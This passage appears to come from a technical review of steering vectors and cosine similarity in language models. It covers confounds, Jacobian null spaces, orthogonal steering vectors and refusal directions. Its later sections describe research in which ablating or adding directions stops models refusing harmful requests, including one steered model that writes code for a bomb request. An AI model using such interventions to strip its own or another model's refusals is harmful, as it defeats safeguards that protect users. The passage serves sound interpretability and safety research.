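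The same artefact occurs in biology. *Diversity by Design* (2025) examines experiments in which researchers alter genes in cells and estimate the effects by subtracting the average gene activity of unaltered control cells. An error in that average shifts all the estimated effects the same way. In simulations, even a modest error improved the score of a trivial method that predicted the same average effect for every alteration.

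The neutral mean can lie away from the centre for two reasons, so write m = μ + e. Here μ is a real difference between the neutral prompts and the others (they might be shorter, for instance), and e is sampling error. If the researcher draws a separate neutral set for each behaviour, the errors e₁ and e₂ are independent and nearly orthogonal:

(p − μ − e₁)·(q − μ − e₂) ≈ |μ|²

Suppose p and q each have squared length 1, while μ and the errors each have squared length 0.5. With one shared neutral set, the cosine is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. With separate sets, it is 0.5/2 = 0.25, because the errors no longer contribute to the dot product but still lengthen both vectors. With unlimited neutral prompts, it would be 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. Separate sets therefore remove the overlap caused by sampling noise, but not the overlap caused by μ.

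A cosine that rises as the sample grows may therefore reflect a shared component that becomes clearer as the noise averages out. *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens* (2026) reports this pattern for gene alterations that had no effect. The cells for each alteration descended from a limited number of ancestors, so random halves of them contained the same families. As the number of cells in each half rose from 23 to 92, the signal common to both halves hardly changed, but in one donor's cells the correlation between the halves rose from 0.08 to 0.24. When the two halves came from different guide molecules aimed at the same gene, the common signal was close to zero.

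One can avoid a neutral set altogether by contrasting each behaviour with the others, but this shifts the chance level too. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, studied eight emotions and subtracted from each emotion's mean the average of the other seven. The eight resulting vectors sum to zero. If K vectors of length 1 sum to zero and their average cosine is r, then

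0 = |v₁ + … + v_K|² = K + K(K − 1)r

so r = −1/(K − 1), or −0.14 for eight emotions. With only two behaviours, it would be −1, whatever the model does. A contrast with a matched opposite for each behaviour, such as honest against dishonest and refusing against complying, has neither problem.

### Correlated labels

Matched opposites do not help if the examples of one behaviour also show the other. Suppose that warmth adds a vector a to the activations and sycophancy adds b, where a and b are orthogonal and have length 1. If 75 per cent of the warm replies are sycophantic but only 25 per cent of the cold ones are, the difference in means for warmth is a + 0.5b. If the reverse also holds, so that 75 per cent of the sycophantic replies and 25 per cent of the others are warm, the difference for sycophancy is b + 0.5a. The cosine between the two is

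2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8

The correlation between the labels is only 0.5. Even with a milder imbalance of 60 to 40, the cosine would be 0.38.

Ogasawara and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to make a model warm but not sycophantic, as one might want for a therapist. They plotted their training examples in the plane of the two steering vectors and found almost none in the quadrant for warm but not sycophantic. They believe that some examples showed both traits, although each was meant to show only one. Steering the model away from sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score from 85 to 46 per cent, but also lowered its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5 per cent. The experiment cannot show whether this happened because the model links the two traits internally or because the examples led the sycophancy vector to include warmth.

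They also tried to separate the traits by changing coordinates so that each steering vector had its own axis. Steering towards warmth and away from sycophancy then gave a warmth score of 42 to 43 per cent, which was higher than the 30 per cent from ordinary steering but still well below the score without steering. Because the new axes are the measured vectors themselves, changing coordinates does not remove any warmth that the sycophancy vector already contains.

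Better data could separate the two directions. If there are examples of warm and cold replies, both sycophantic and non-sycophantic, a researcher can measure the difference between warm and cold replies within each group and average the two differences. In the example above, this recovers a exactly. But if one of the four combinations is nearly empty, one of the differences depends on a handful of examples. A researcher could drop that difference, but would then have to assume that warmth changes the activations in the same way whether or not a reply is sycophantic. Refusal raises a similar difficulty, because harmful prompts are mostly the ones that a model refuses.

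### The same problem in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have for years debated a closely related inference from representational similarity analysis. In this method, they show the same images to two systems, such as a brain and an artificial neural network, and measure how much each system's activity differs between the two images in every pair. They then correlate the two sets of differences. Many have read a high correlation as a sign that the systems process images alike.

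Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built networks for which this reading is false. They trained one network to classify ordinary pictures from ten categories. They trained a second on copies of the pictures with one added pixel whose position revealed the category. The second network relied on the pixel so completely that it performed near chance without it. The team had chosen the pixel positions so that the distances between them mirrored the first network's distances between categories. On pictures with the pixel, the two networks' similarity score was close to the maximum. It was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to those distances.

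Dujmović and colleagues also chose patch positions to fit recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. Networks that relied on these small white patches matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did. In a further test, they did not fit the positions to any recording. They placed the patches for related categories near each other, with animate things in one region and inanimate things in another, and these networks matched human brain activity as well as a normally trained network did. Any property that follows the same hierarchy, such as colour or texture, could therefore produce a high score. They call this the mimic effect. Their experiments show that it can happen, and they argue that it is plausible in common data sets, but they acknowledge that they have not shown that it explains any published result.

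Their method compares two systems and a cosine between behaviours compares two directions in one model, but in both cases a pattern in the inputs can produce the whole score. The reverse error is also possible, where a similarity score changes although the encoded information does not. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four artificial neurons that each respond most strongly to one angle on a circle. Rotating all four preferred angles together changes the similarity between the responses to two angles 90 degrees apart from 0 to as much as 0.5, even though a linear readout can still recover every angle perfectly.

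### Crossed designs and new templates

The most direct remedy for a suspected confound is to vary it independently of the behaviour. A crossed design does this by pairing every version of the behaviour equally often with every version of the confound. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, crossed 171 emotions with 100 topics and used 12 stories for each combination, 205,200 in all. If a story's activation is roughly the sum of a topic part tᵢ and an emotion part eⱼ, the mean for emotion j is t̄ + eⱼ, where t̄ is the average topic part. Because t̄ is the same for every emotion, subtracting the overall mean removes it.

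The design removes only the effects of the factors it crosses, and the choice of writer isn't one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all of Hollowell's stories, and Hollowell describes the result as the way Gemma-2-27B represents emotion as Claude writes it. Using a single writer could affect the cosine similarity between directions, since Scherbakov and colleagues' directions for the same concept depended partly on which model had written the stories.

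Hollowell also tested the directions on text from other sources. For each pair of emotions, Hollowell correlated the two directions' readings across tokens and compared the result with the cosine between the directions. The agreement was 0.907, and it fell only to 0.895 when Hollowell subtracted each document's average reading to remove the effect of its overall topic. This is weaker support than it looks, because two directions with a high cosine tend to give similar readings on almost any text. But the small drop suggests that the documents' topics had little to do with the agreement.

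Another precaution is to use separate prompts and a different template for each behaviour, so that no template can add the same c to both, but this makes a low cosine hard to interpret. Braun trained steering vectors with seven types of prompt, and vectors for the same data but different templates had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, even though no type of prompt steered consistently better than the others. A low cosine between behaviours with different templates could therefore be due to the templates alone.

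A researcher can correct for the effect of a shared template by computing each direction with two templates. Suppose that the two honesty directions have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, as do the two refusal directions, and that an honesty direction from one template has a cosine of 0.3 with a refusal direction from the other. The correction for noise also applies here, with the template's contribution treated as the error, and gives 0.3 / √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6. It assumes that the two templates' contributions are unrelated. If honesty and refusal had a cosine of 0.7 when they shared a template, the drop to 0.3 would show that the shared template was responsible for much of the similarity.

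### Projecting out what neutral text contains

All these remedies require the researcher to know, or guess, what c is. A more general one tries to remove it from the directions afterwards. One runs the model on neutral text, finds the principal components along which the activations vary most, and collects them as the columns of a matrix U. One then replaces each direction v by

v′ = v − UUᵀv

which has no component along any of them. Khan and colleagues used 12,810 neutral texts and removed the components that explained half of the variance. Hollowell applied the same threshold to 500 neutral dialogues, which took away 18 per cent of the squared length of the emotion vectors.

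Something common in neutral text can still matter for the behaviour. Khan and colleagues warn that the projection may discard information about sentiment along with the noise, so they report all their results with and without it. The projection made the directions better at recognising emotions, but did not consistently improve predictions of whether a text was positive or negative. The same problem applies to the good–bad axis that Scherbakov and colleagues found. Removing that axis would lower the cosine between trust and collaboration, but whether the lower value is more accurate depends on whether the model uses the axis to produce both behaviours.

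*Binding-Motivated Contextuality* (2026), which sets out a test for a mechanism common to perception and judgement, shows that adjusting for a nuisance factor can leave a spurious correlation or remove a real one. Suppose two scores each consist half of a common nuisance factor and half of noise, and a researcher adjusts each score with its own control measurement of the same composition. The scores correlate at 0.5 before the adjustment and still at 1/6 afterwards, although they share no mechanism. If the controls also pick up a mechanism that the scores do share, the adjustment removes that too and "manufactures a null".

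### A shared component that was the cause

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied a case in which the component common to many directions turned out to be the mechanism. The subject is how a language model's own answer affects its next one. Asked whether chess is a sport and then whether chess is mainly a hobby, a model may answer the second question differently depending on what it said to the first. Armstrong tested 22 open models with 3,600 ordered pairs of yes-or-no questions about 120 things, from chess to penguins. Each conversation contained a first answer that Armstrong had inserted, either Yes or No, and the two versions differed in that one token. The coupling between the questions is

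κ = ℓ(second question | first answer Yes) − ℓ(second question | first answer No)

where ℓ is the log-odds that the model answers Yes. If a first answer of Yes raises the probability of a second Yes from 50 to 73 per cent, compared with a first answer of No, κ is about 1.

For each question, Armstrong subtracted the activation at the answer token after No from the activation after Yes and called the result the commitment direction. The cosine between two questions' directions predicted their coupling on new subjects, with a rank correlation between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model. Similar questions would probably have both similar directions and strong coupling, so Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the wording and of the model's state just before the answer. The correlation fell to between 0.27 and 0.68, so resemblance between the questions explains only part of the prediction.

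Each commitment direction is the difference between a Yes and a No, so one would expect them to have something in common. Armstrong averaged them to get a shared direction g, which is the c of the earlier formula. The coupling depends largely on g, so projecting it out as a suspected artefact of the yes-or-no format would remove most of the effect being studied. When Armstrong ablated g across a band of layers, at most 17 per cent of the coupling remained in any model. Ablating a random direction left 75 to 106 per cent in the models trained to follow instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2 per cent remained after ablating g and 98 per cent after ablating a random direction.

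Armstrong also split the commitment directions into the part along g and the rest, and added each part separately at a single layer to a conversation that contained a No. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the whole direction reproduced 41 per cent of the coupling, the part along g 32 per cent and the rest 6 per cent. Projecting out g would therefore have removed most of the direction's effect. Gemma-2-27B was an exception, with 12 per cent for the part along g and 15 per cent for the rest. In some models, the standard clean-up with neutral text could easily have done the same as projecting out g. In Gemma-2-27B, activations on ordinary text varied 63 times as much along g as along an average direction, so g probably lies largely within the components that the clean-up removes.

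Even here, the cosine did not determine whether a first Yes made a second Yes more or less likely. In one version of Qwen3-4B, a first Yes made a second more likely in only 12 per cent of pairs when the system prompt asked the model to answer as a member of the public in a survey, but in 81 per cent when it described the model as a helpful assistant. The cosines predicted how the pairs ranked on this effect about equally well under both prompts.

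Moreover, g is not specific to consistency between answers. Armstrong repeated the ablation but left the first token of the text alone, because changing it had badly damaged some models' general performance. Most models then gave the same answers to single questions as before, but Qwen3-4B kept only 66 per cent of its answers and Qwen3-1.7B only 60 per cent. Armstrong concludes that g carries part of a model's general tendency to answer yes or no. The format of the questions may therefore explain why their directions overlap, even though the overlapping part is what links the answers.

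## Can orthogonal directions have the same effect?

Cosine similarity compares two directions at a single layer, but their effect on the output also depends on the later layers, which can respond strongly to some parts of the space and hardly at all to others. Two orthogonal directions can therefore have the same effect, and two nearly parallel ones can have opposite effects.

### How later layers change angles

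Let f be the part of the model after the chosen layer, so that f(h) is a later activation or the list of scores for the next token. For a small enough strength α,

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of f at h. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in output i per unit of change in coordinate j. Steering along v moves the output along Jv, so two steering vectors u and v have similar effects when Ju and Jv are similar, whatever the angle between u and v.

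Suppose a toy model has three activations and two outputs, and

J = [[1, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. The first output adds the first two activations, and the second copies the third. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are orthogonal, but J turns both into (1, 0), so their effects are identical.

The opposite happens when J shrinks one axis and stretches another. Let J = diag(0.1, 10). The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, while their effects, (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), have a cosine of −0.98. The two vectors differ only in the sign of their small second coordinate, but the later layers respond mostly to that coordinate.

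In general, the cosine between two effects is

cos(Ju, Jv) = uᵀJᵀJv / √(uᵀJᵀJu · vᵀJᵀJv)

which is the cosine under the inner product M = JᵀJ. At the model's last step, J is the unembedding matrix, and this choice agrees with Park and colleagues' causal inner product for directions added to λ, apart from a correction for the average token. Earlier in the model, J also depends on the prompt, because attention weights and neurons respond differently to different text. Two vectors can have the same effect on a question about chemistry and different effects on one about law. The formula is also only a first-order approximation, and a large α can take the activation far enough from h for J to change.

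One experiment in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) suggests that angles are a poor guide to steering even within one concept. For each test sample, it measures the steering strength at which the target concept first appears in the output. Across pairs of samples, the correlation between the cosine of the two samples' difference vectors and the gap between their strengths was −0.034, which is not significantly different from zero. If angles determined how a model responds to steering, samples with similar directions should have needed similar strengths, although a single threshold is a coarse summary of that response.

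### The null space

In the first toy example, the two vectors differ by (1, −1, 0), and J turns this difference into (0, 0). The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space. Two steering vectors have the same first-order effect exactly when their difference lies in J's null space.

Any vector v is a sum r + n, where n lies in the null space and r is orthogonal to it. Only r affects the output. In the example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both have r = (½, ½, 0), while their n parts are (½, −½, 0) and (−½, ½, 0). The dot product of the r parts is ½ and that of the n parts is −½. These cancel, so the two vectors are orthogonal even though the parts that affect the output are identical.

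The directions for honesty and refusal could also have the same r and opposite n, with n as long as r. Their cosine would then be 0, although steering with either would have the same effect. A cosine of 0.5 could also come entirely from n, and the overlap would then not affect the output.

Orthogonal directions can have nearly the same effect even without an exact null space, if the Jacobian J from one layer to a later one amplifies some directions much more than others. For example, J = diag(10, 0.1) maps the orthogonal vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), whose cosine is 0.9998. This matters because a real model may have hardly any exact null space. Layers only add to the residual stream, so J is the identity plus the response of the layers in between, and a direction v disappears only if those layers add exactly −v.

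### Hundreds of "write code" vectors

The LessWrong post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024) showed that a model can have hundreds of orthogonal directions with the same effect. The model was Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions and so can hold at most 2,048 mutually orthogonal vectors.

The experiment started with a steering vector that made the model respond in Python. When asked how to build a bomb, the steered model wrote a class called Bomb instead of refusing. The vector came from an existing method that searches for vectors of a fixed length, here 7, that change the activations at layer 16 as much as possible when added at layer 8.

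Jacob G-W then trained a new vector by gradient descent to reproduce the layer-16 activations that the original vector had caused, averaged over the prompt's tokens. After each training step, the algorithm projected the new vector onto the subspace orthogonal to the original. It then trained a third vector orthogonal to the first two, and so on.

This produced 1,558 vectors before their lengths started to fall to zero, but not all of them worked. Up to about number 700, the next-token probabilities on the bomb prompt stayed very close to those under the original vector. The outputs generally remained code up to the 800s, although number 893 gave what looked like JavaScript. From around number 1,032, most vectors led to either a refusal or an answer without code, and by about number 1,300 most led to refusals.

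The new vectors also had to be almost three times as long as the original to have the same effect, with lengths near 20. When Jacob G-W scaled some of them down to 7, the model refused as it normally would.

The training objective required these vectors to converge by layer 16, so only the number of solutions is surprising. A commenter found that the layer-16 activations under different coding vectors were nearly collinear, while those under random vectors were much less alike. This confirms that the optimisation succeeded, but it isn't independent evidence that orthogonal directions tend to converge.

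The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses 800 directions when it writes code on its own. Jacob G-W suggests that the vectors might be artificial inputs unlike those the model normally receives, and takes their unusual length as some evidence for this. But the vectors also worked on other types of prompts. The post proposes testing this directly by having the model write code without steering and checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations. If none are, the vectors can make the model write code without being part of how it normally does so.

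### Does each vector contain a little of one true direction?

One reply to the post was that there may be a single true code direction d, and that each of the 800 vectors works because it contains some of it. The commenter suggested a cosine of about 0.3 with d as possibly sufficient. For exactly orthogonal vectors, this is easy to check. If v₁, …, v_n are orthogonal unit vectors and d has length 1, then

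(v₁·d)² + … + (v_n·d)² ≤ 1

because the left-hand side is the squared length of the part of d that lies in the space they span. A cosine of 0.3 contributes 0.09 to the sum, so at most 11 vectors can reach it. For 800 vectors, the average squared cosine is at most 1/800, and the average cosine is therefore at most 0.035.

This doesn't rule out the reply, since a long vector can have a small cosine with d and still have a useful component along it. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along d. The original vector, of length 7, would need a cosine of only 0.10 to have the same component. Another commenter made a similar estimate, using a looser bound for vectors that are only nearly orthogonal, and thought the figures plausible.

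But they have awkward consequences. If a component of 0.7 along d is enough, a vector of length 0.7 pointing exactly along d should have the same effect as the original vector of length 7. The original came from a search for the largest change a vector of length 7 could make, so that search would have missed a direction about ten times as efficient. The cosine between d and a random direction in 2,048 dimensions also has a standard deviation of 0.022, so about one random vector in 18 would have a cosine above 0.035. At length 20, each of these would have a component above 0.7 along d and should make the model write code. The post does not test this, but the test would be simple.

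Jacob G-W also tried steering with averages of the vectors. The average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal. The average of the first three made the model comply without writing code, and the average of two sometimes produced code and sometimes a refusal. At first, these results seemed to show that the vectors do not combine.

A commenter pointed out that the average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has a length of 20/√n. For 20 vectors this is about 4.5, and single vectors had already stopped working at a length of 7. Jacob G-W then multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length to about 20, and steering with them produced code again.

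The effect cannot depend only on the component along a single direction d. If every vector has a component of 0.7 along d, then so does their average before rescaling, while the parts that differ between vectors shrink. If only the component along d mattered, the unscaled average should have worked at least as well as a single vector, but it failed.

The effects of the 800 vectors on code are not independent either. In a rescaled average of 20 vectors, each contributes a length of 4.5, which would not be enough to produce code on its own. Together they still produce code, so later layers must combine their contributions in some non-linear way. Another commenter proposed that each vector promotes a different token that is common in code, and that the model continues in code once it has planned for such a token. This would explain why there are so many vectors, but not obviously why the rescaled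 averages work.

### Convergence without a matching objective

We have weaker evidence that orthogonal directions would have similar effects if nobody had trained them to match. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report that seven types of prompt produced differing vectors, all of which shifted behaviour the intended way on average. But steering often had the opposite effect on individual samples, so two vectors can have equal average effects while helping on different prompts.

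Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, looked for orthogonal vectors for reasoning and got a different result from Jacob G-W. They trained a steering vector using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to math problems. At layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they trained two more vectors, orthogonal to the original and to each other. Neither matched the original's accuracy, and accuracy fell with each additional vector.

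Some decline is expected, since each new vector must come from a smaller space. But excluding one or two dimensions out of thousands should hardly matter if the model has hundreds of equally good directions. The difference may come from the objective. Jacob G-W optimised vectors to reproduce specific activations, whereas a reward for correct answers gives much less information about how to change the vector. Better mathematical reasoning may also require a more specific change than switching to code does. Results from two layers of one model are not enough to decide between these explanations.

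Sinii and colleagues also found that vectors can converge in their effects without being trained to do so. They trained separate vectors at different layers and tracked the shift each one caused through the rest of the model. At layer 20, the shift from the layer-14 vector had an average cosine of only 0.11 with the vector trained at layer 20. But at the final layer, the average shifts from the two vectors had a cosine of at least 0.75, as did those from every other pair of layers, excluding the last layer. Both vectors had the same training goal, which probably explains some of this agreement.

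They nevertheless argue that steering vectors at different layers improve accuracy through different mechanisms. The vector for the last layer closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and full training. It mainly raised the probability of starting the answer with "To", and adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about 75 per cent of the same gain without any steering. The vector for the second-to-last layer improved accuracy further, mostly through its effect on the final MLP.

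*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole et al., 2026) compares directions from methods with different objectives. One direction came from a probe and the others from LoRA and ReFT, which fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights or activations. Here, each addition could write along only one direction per layer. Across 11 tasks and four models, the probe's directions had average absolute cosines of 0.01 to 0.05 with the fine-tuned ones. The two kinds of fine-tuned directions had cosines of 0.01 to 0.19 with each other. Hsu and colleagues report that the methods still produced similar behaviour on most tasks.

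For example, one task was to make a model reason step by step through school mathematics problems when the prompt asked only for the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine between the probe's direction and either fine-tuned direction was 0.01, about the value expected by chance. Accuracy rose from 24 per cent to 92 per cent with the probe's direction, 80 per cent with LoRA and 82 per cent with ReFT.

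This is less informative than it looks, because the direction was not the only thing that determined the intervention. Hsu and colleagues' method computes a separate strength for each token and layer:

h ← h + (c·h + b)v

Training adjusts c and b but leaves v fixed, so the intervention can act strongly on some tokens, do nothing on others and reverse its sign where that helps. With this flexibility, random directions did about as well as the probe's on six of the 11 tasks. On a task where models had to write programs in C++ without being told to, both the probe's directions and random ones raised accuracy by 62 points, averaged over the four models. With one fixed strength, the probe's directions still raised it by 57 points, but random ones raised it by only 1. If almost any direction works, the success of two orthogonal ones is not evidence that they have anything special in common.

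Hsu and colleagues also tested how well each direction could be used to detect the relevant concept in Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that saw only the activation's component along one direction had an average accuracy of 95 per cent with the probe's directions, 72 per cent with LoRA's and 69 per cent with ReFT's, compared with 67 per cent with random directions. The directions from all three methods can drive the behaviour, but the fine-tuned ones carry little information about the concept on ordinary prompts.

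Whether interventions have the same effect also depends on what one measures. When Hsu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B to refuse toxic requests, the three methods improved its score on that task by 44 to 46 points. But average accuracy over all 11 tasks fell by 30 points with the probe's directions, 34 with LoRA and 55 with ReFT.

Similar behaviour is therefore not enough to show that orthogonal directions use the same mechanism. Tracing their effects through the model would give better evidence. Cheng and colleagues did this for refusal vectors with low cosine similarity and found overlapping circuits.

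### Are steering vectors identifiable?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, draw a more general conclusion from the null space. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from multiples of it, has the same effect on the output for every prompt and strength. Their main proposition says that steering vectors are not identifiable within the linear approximation. The proof takes any v₀ in the null space and observes that

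J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv

for every number β. There are thus infinitely many vectors with the same effect as v, and collecting more outputs cannot tell them apart.

The argument is correct if J has a null space and the null spaces for different prompts have some direction in common. But all the equivalent vectors have the same active part r and differ only in n, so exactly one component of v may still produce the whole effect. Behaviour alone cannot identify v, but a researcher who extracts a steering vector also has access to the model. They can estimate J to find r, and look at ordinary activations to see which of the equivalent vectors the model produces.

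Venkatesh and Kurapath then tested whether the problem is large in practice. They computed difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 50 prompt pairs for each trait. They compared steering with v to steering with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random unit vector orthogonal to v. Separate classifiers scored the outputs for each trait.

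Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. They treat an absolute value below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average absolute value was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. On 100 test prompts, chance would give about 0.11 if all the scores were independent, so the results are compatible with no difference.

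However, two interventions can also be indistinguishable because neither has much effect. The paper plots the trait scores at strengths from 0 to 3, but it does not report Cohen's d for v against no steering. A difference of 0.12 between v and v + v⊥ would be strong evidence that they are equivalent if v itself changed formality by 2, but not if v changed it by only 0.15.

The size of the perturbation matters just as much. The added vector has length 1, but v is a difference in means that was not rescaled, and the paper does not give its length. If v has length 10, the cosine between v and v + v⊥ is 10/√101, or 0.995, so the two vectors are almost identical. If v has length 1, the cosine is 0.71. Even then, v + v⊥ contains the whole of v, so the test shows that v still works after an orthogonal vector is added to it, but not that an orthogonal vector could replace v.

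An additional experiment used random perturbations of the same length as v and measured how far they moved the model's next-token scores. Adding v⊥ moved the scores 85 to 105 per cent as far as v did in Qwen, and 54 to 84 per cent as far in Llama. If v⊥ were in the null space, adding it would not have moved them at all.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise instead that adding v⊥ changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. The ratio of the two changes was between 0.47 and 0.73. But this comparison favours v⊥ from the start, because the replacement also removes v. If the effects of v and the random vector are orthogonal, Pythagoras' theorem gives the expected distance for the replacement:

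| Model and trait | No steering to v | v to v + v⊥ | v to random vector | Expected for random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 44 | 41 | 58 | 60 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 166 | 164 |
| Llama, formality | 119 | 64 | 137 | 135 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206 | 121 | 227 | 239 |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the squares of the first two distances. The measured distance is close to this value in these four cases and within 15 per cent of it in all ten. If v and v⊥ move the scores equally far, the expected ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Qwen's ratios are very close to that, at 0.67 to 0.73. Random directions in general would therefore be expected to give a ratio below 1, so such a ratio is not a sign of a null space.

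The paper also offers a more modest explanation. It compares v to a steady wind and the perturbation to turbulence, which may have as much energy but does not consistently push a trait in one direction. This is plausible and would explain how the trait scores could stay the same while the next-token scores changed a great deal. But if so, the vectors are equivalent only as measured by a classifier for one trait, which is a weaker claim than that they produce the same output.

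Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86 to 94 per cent of the space is inert, but they calculated this from how much activations vary across 200 prompts, not from J. If each prompt supplies one activation, the activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 95 per cent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look empty whatever the later layers do. Adding a direction along which activations hardly vary on ordinary prompts may still have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the two spaces coincide. The reported fractions also don't follow from the reported ranks, since a rank of 57 in 4,096 dimensions leaves 98.6 per cent, not 94.3.

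Some of their results are evidence against equivalence. In a test with 50 random vectors per trait, the average difference was above the threshold of 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In another test, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The authors attribute this to the greater variance of the classifiers for those traits. But Cohen's d divides the difference by the standard deviation, so greater variance would normally lower d for a given difference.

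The experiment closest to the question of orthogonal directions compared the difference in means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, while Cohen's d between their steering effects stayed below 0.27. Venkatesh and Kurapath highlight sentiment in Llama, where two vectors they describe as pointing in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.54) gave results that differed by only 0.19.

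A cosine of −0.54 corresponds to an angle of about 123 degrees, while opposite directions are 180 degrees apart. More importantly, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If p is the direction of greatest variance, so is −p, and software may return either. The paper gives no rule for choosing between them, so the cosine could just as well have been 0.54, and its sign is not evidence of how the two methods' directions are related.

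The sign matters for steering, though, because adding p and adding −p are different interventions. If p made the text more positive by as much as the difference in means did, despite having a negative component along it, that would be a striking example of angles failing to predict effects. It would not be an example if neither vector changed sentiment much. To distinguish these cases, one could steer with p, −p and the difference in means, all scaled to the same length, and compare each result with unsteered text.

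## Do different refusal directions use one mechanism or several?

Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly on refusal, where several groups have found different directions that control the same behaviour. In an early study, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a single direction for each chat model by subtracting its mean activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. Ablating this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues called the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal.

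More than one direction can pass both the ablation test and the addition test. Suppose a late component adds the readings x and y along two orthogonal directions, and the model refuses when x + y exceeds 1.5. Both readings are 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. Ablating either direction on a harmful prompt lowers the total to 1, so the model stops refusing. Adding 2 along either direction makes it refuse a harmless request. Each direction is therefore "necessary and sufficient", although different parts of the model could compute x and y. The component that adds the readings can be called a switch, and the computations that produce x and y its routes. Two refusal directions could share a switch, a route, both or neither.

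### Searching for more refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. Their search starts from a random direction and adjusts it until adding it causes refusals and ablating it prevents them. It also penalises changes that ablation causes in answers to harmless requests.

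This penalty weakened the apparent link between refusal and truthfulness. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8 per cent. Ablating the direction found by the search lowered it only to 56.7 per cent. Across seven models, the loss was on average 40 per cent smaller with the direction from the search. Some of the damage to truthfulness therefore came from the choice of vector to ablate rather than from the loss of refusal.

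Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several orthogonal unit vectors b₁, …, b_N at once, such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with all λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0,

also controls refusal. They call such a set a concept cone. The weights cannot be negative, because subtracting one of the vectors would work against refusal. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened faster in the smaller models.

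A single mechanism could account for a five-dimensional cone of refusal directions. For example, one switch could respond to the residual stream's component along the centre of the cone, (b₁ + … + b₅)/√5. Any unit vector in the cone has a component of at least 1/√5, or about 0.45, along this centre, so adding any of them would increase the value the switch responds to. The component is smallest for b₁ to b₅, which fits the team's observation that performance tends to deteriorate there first.

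The effects of ablation are harder to explain with one switch. If an activation has equal components along all five vectors, ablating one lowers the switch's reading by only a fifth. This would stop a refusal only if the reading was barely above the threshold, or if later layers amplified the drop. The cones are therefore some evidence for a more complicated mechanism, mainly because of the ablation results.

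### Orthogonality and representational independence

Ablating a direction leaves the activation's component along an orthogonal direction unchanged at the same layer, but it changes the input to later layers, whose outputs can then alter that component.

To check whether this happens, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means. They then measured the cosine between each direction and the last token's activation at each layer, using 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers, so part of each ablation's effect on refusal may have come from weakening the other direction.

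They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set,

cos(h, λ) = cos(h₋μ, λ) and cos(h, μ) = cos(h₋λ, μ)

where h is the normal activation and h₋μ is the activation at that layer when one ablates μ there and at all earlier layers. (A cosine also depends on the length of the activation. If h = (3, 4), ablating the second axis raises the cosine with the first from 0.6 to 1, although the component along the first is still 3. This matters less when μ accounts for only a small part of h.)

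With an added penalty for breaking this condition, the search found a refusal direction almost independent of the difference in means, then further directions, each almost independent of all those before it. Each affected refusal more than a random direction would, but later directions had weaker effects. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of these directions together weakened refusal further, whereas ablating several differences in means from different layers weakened it no more than ablating one. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusals.

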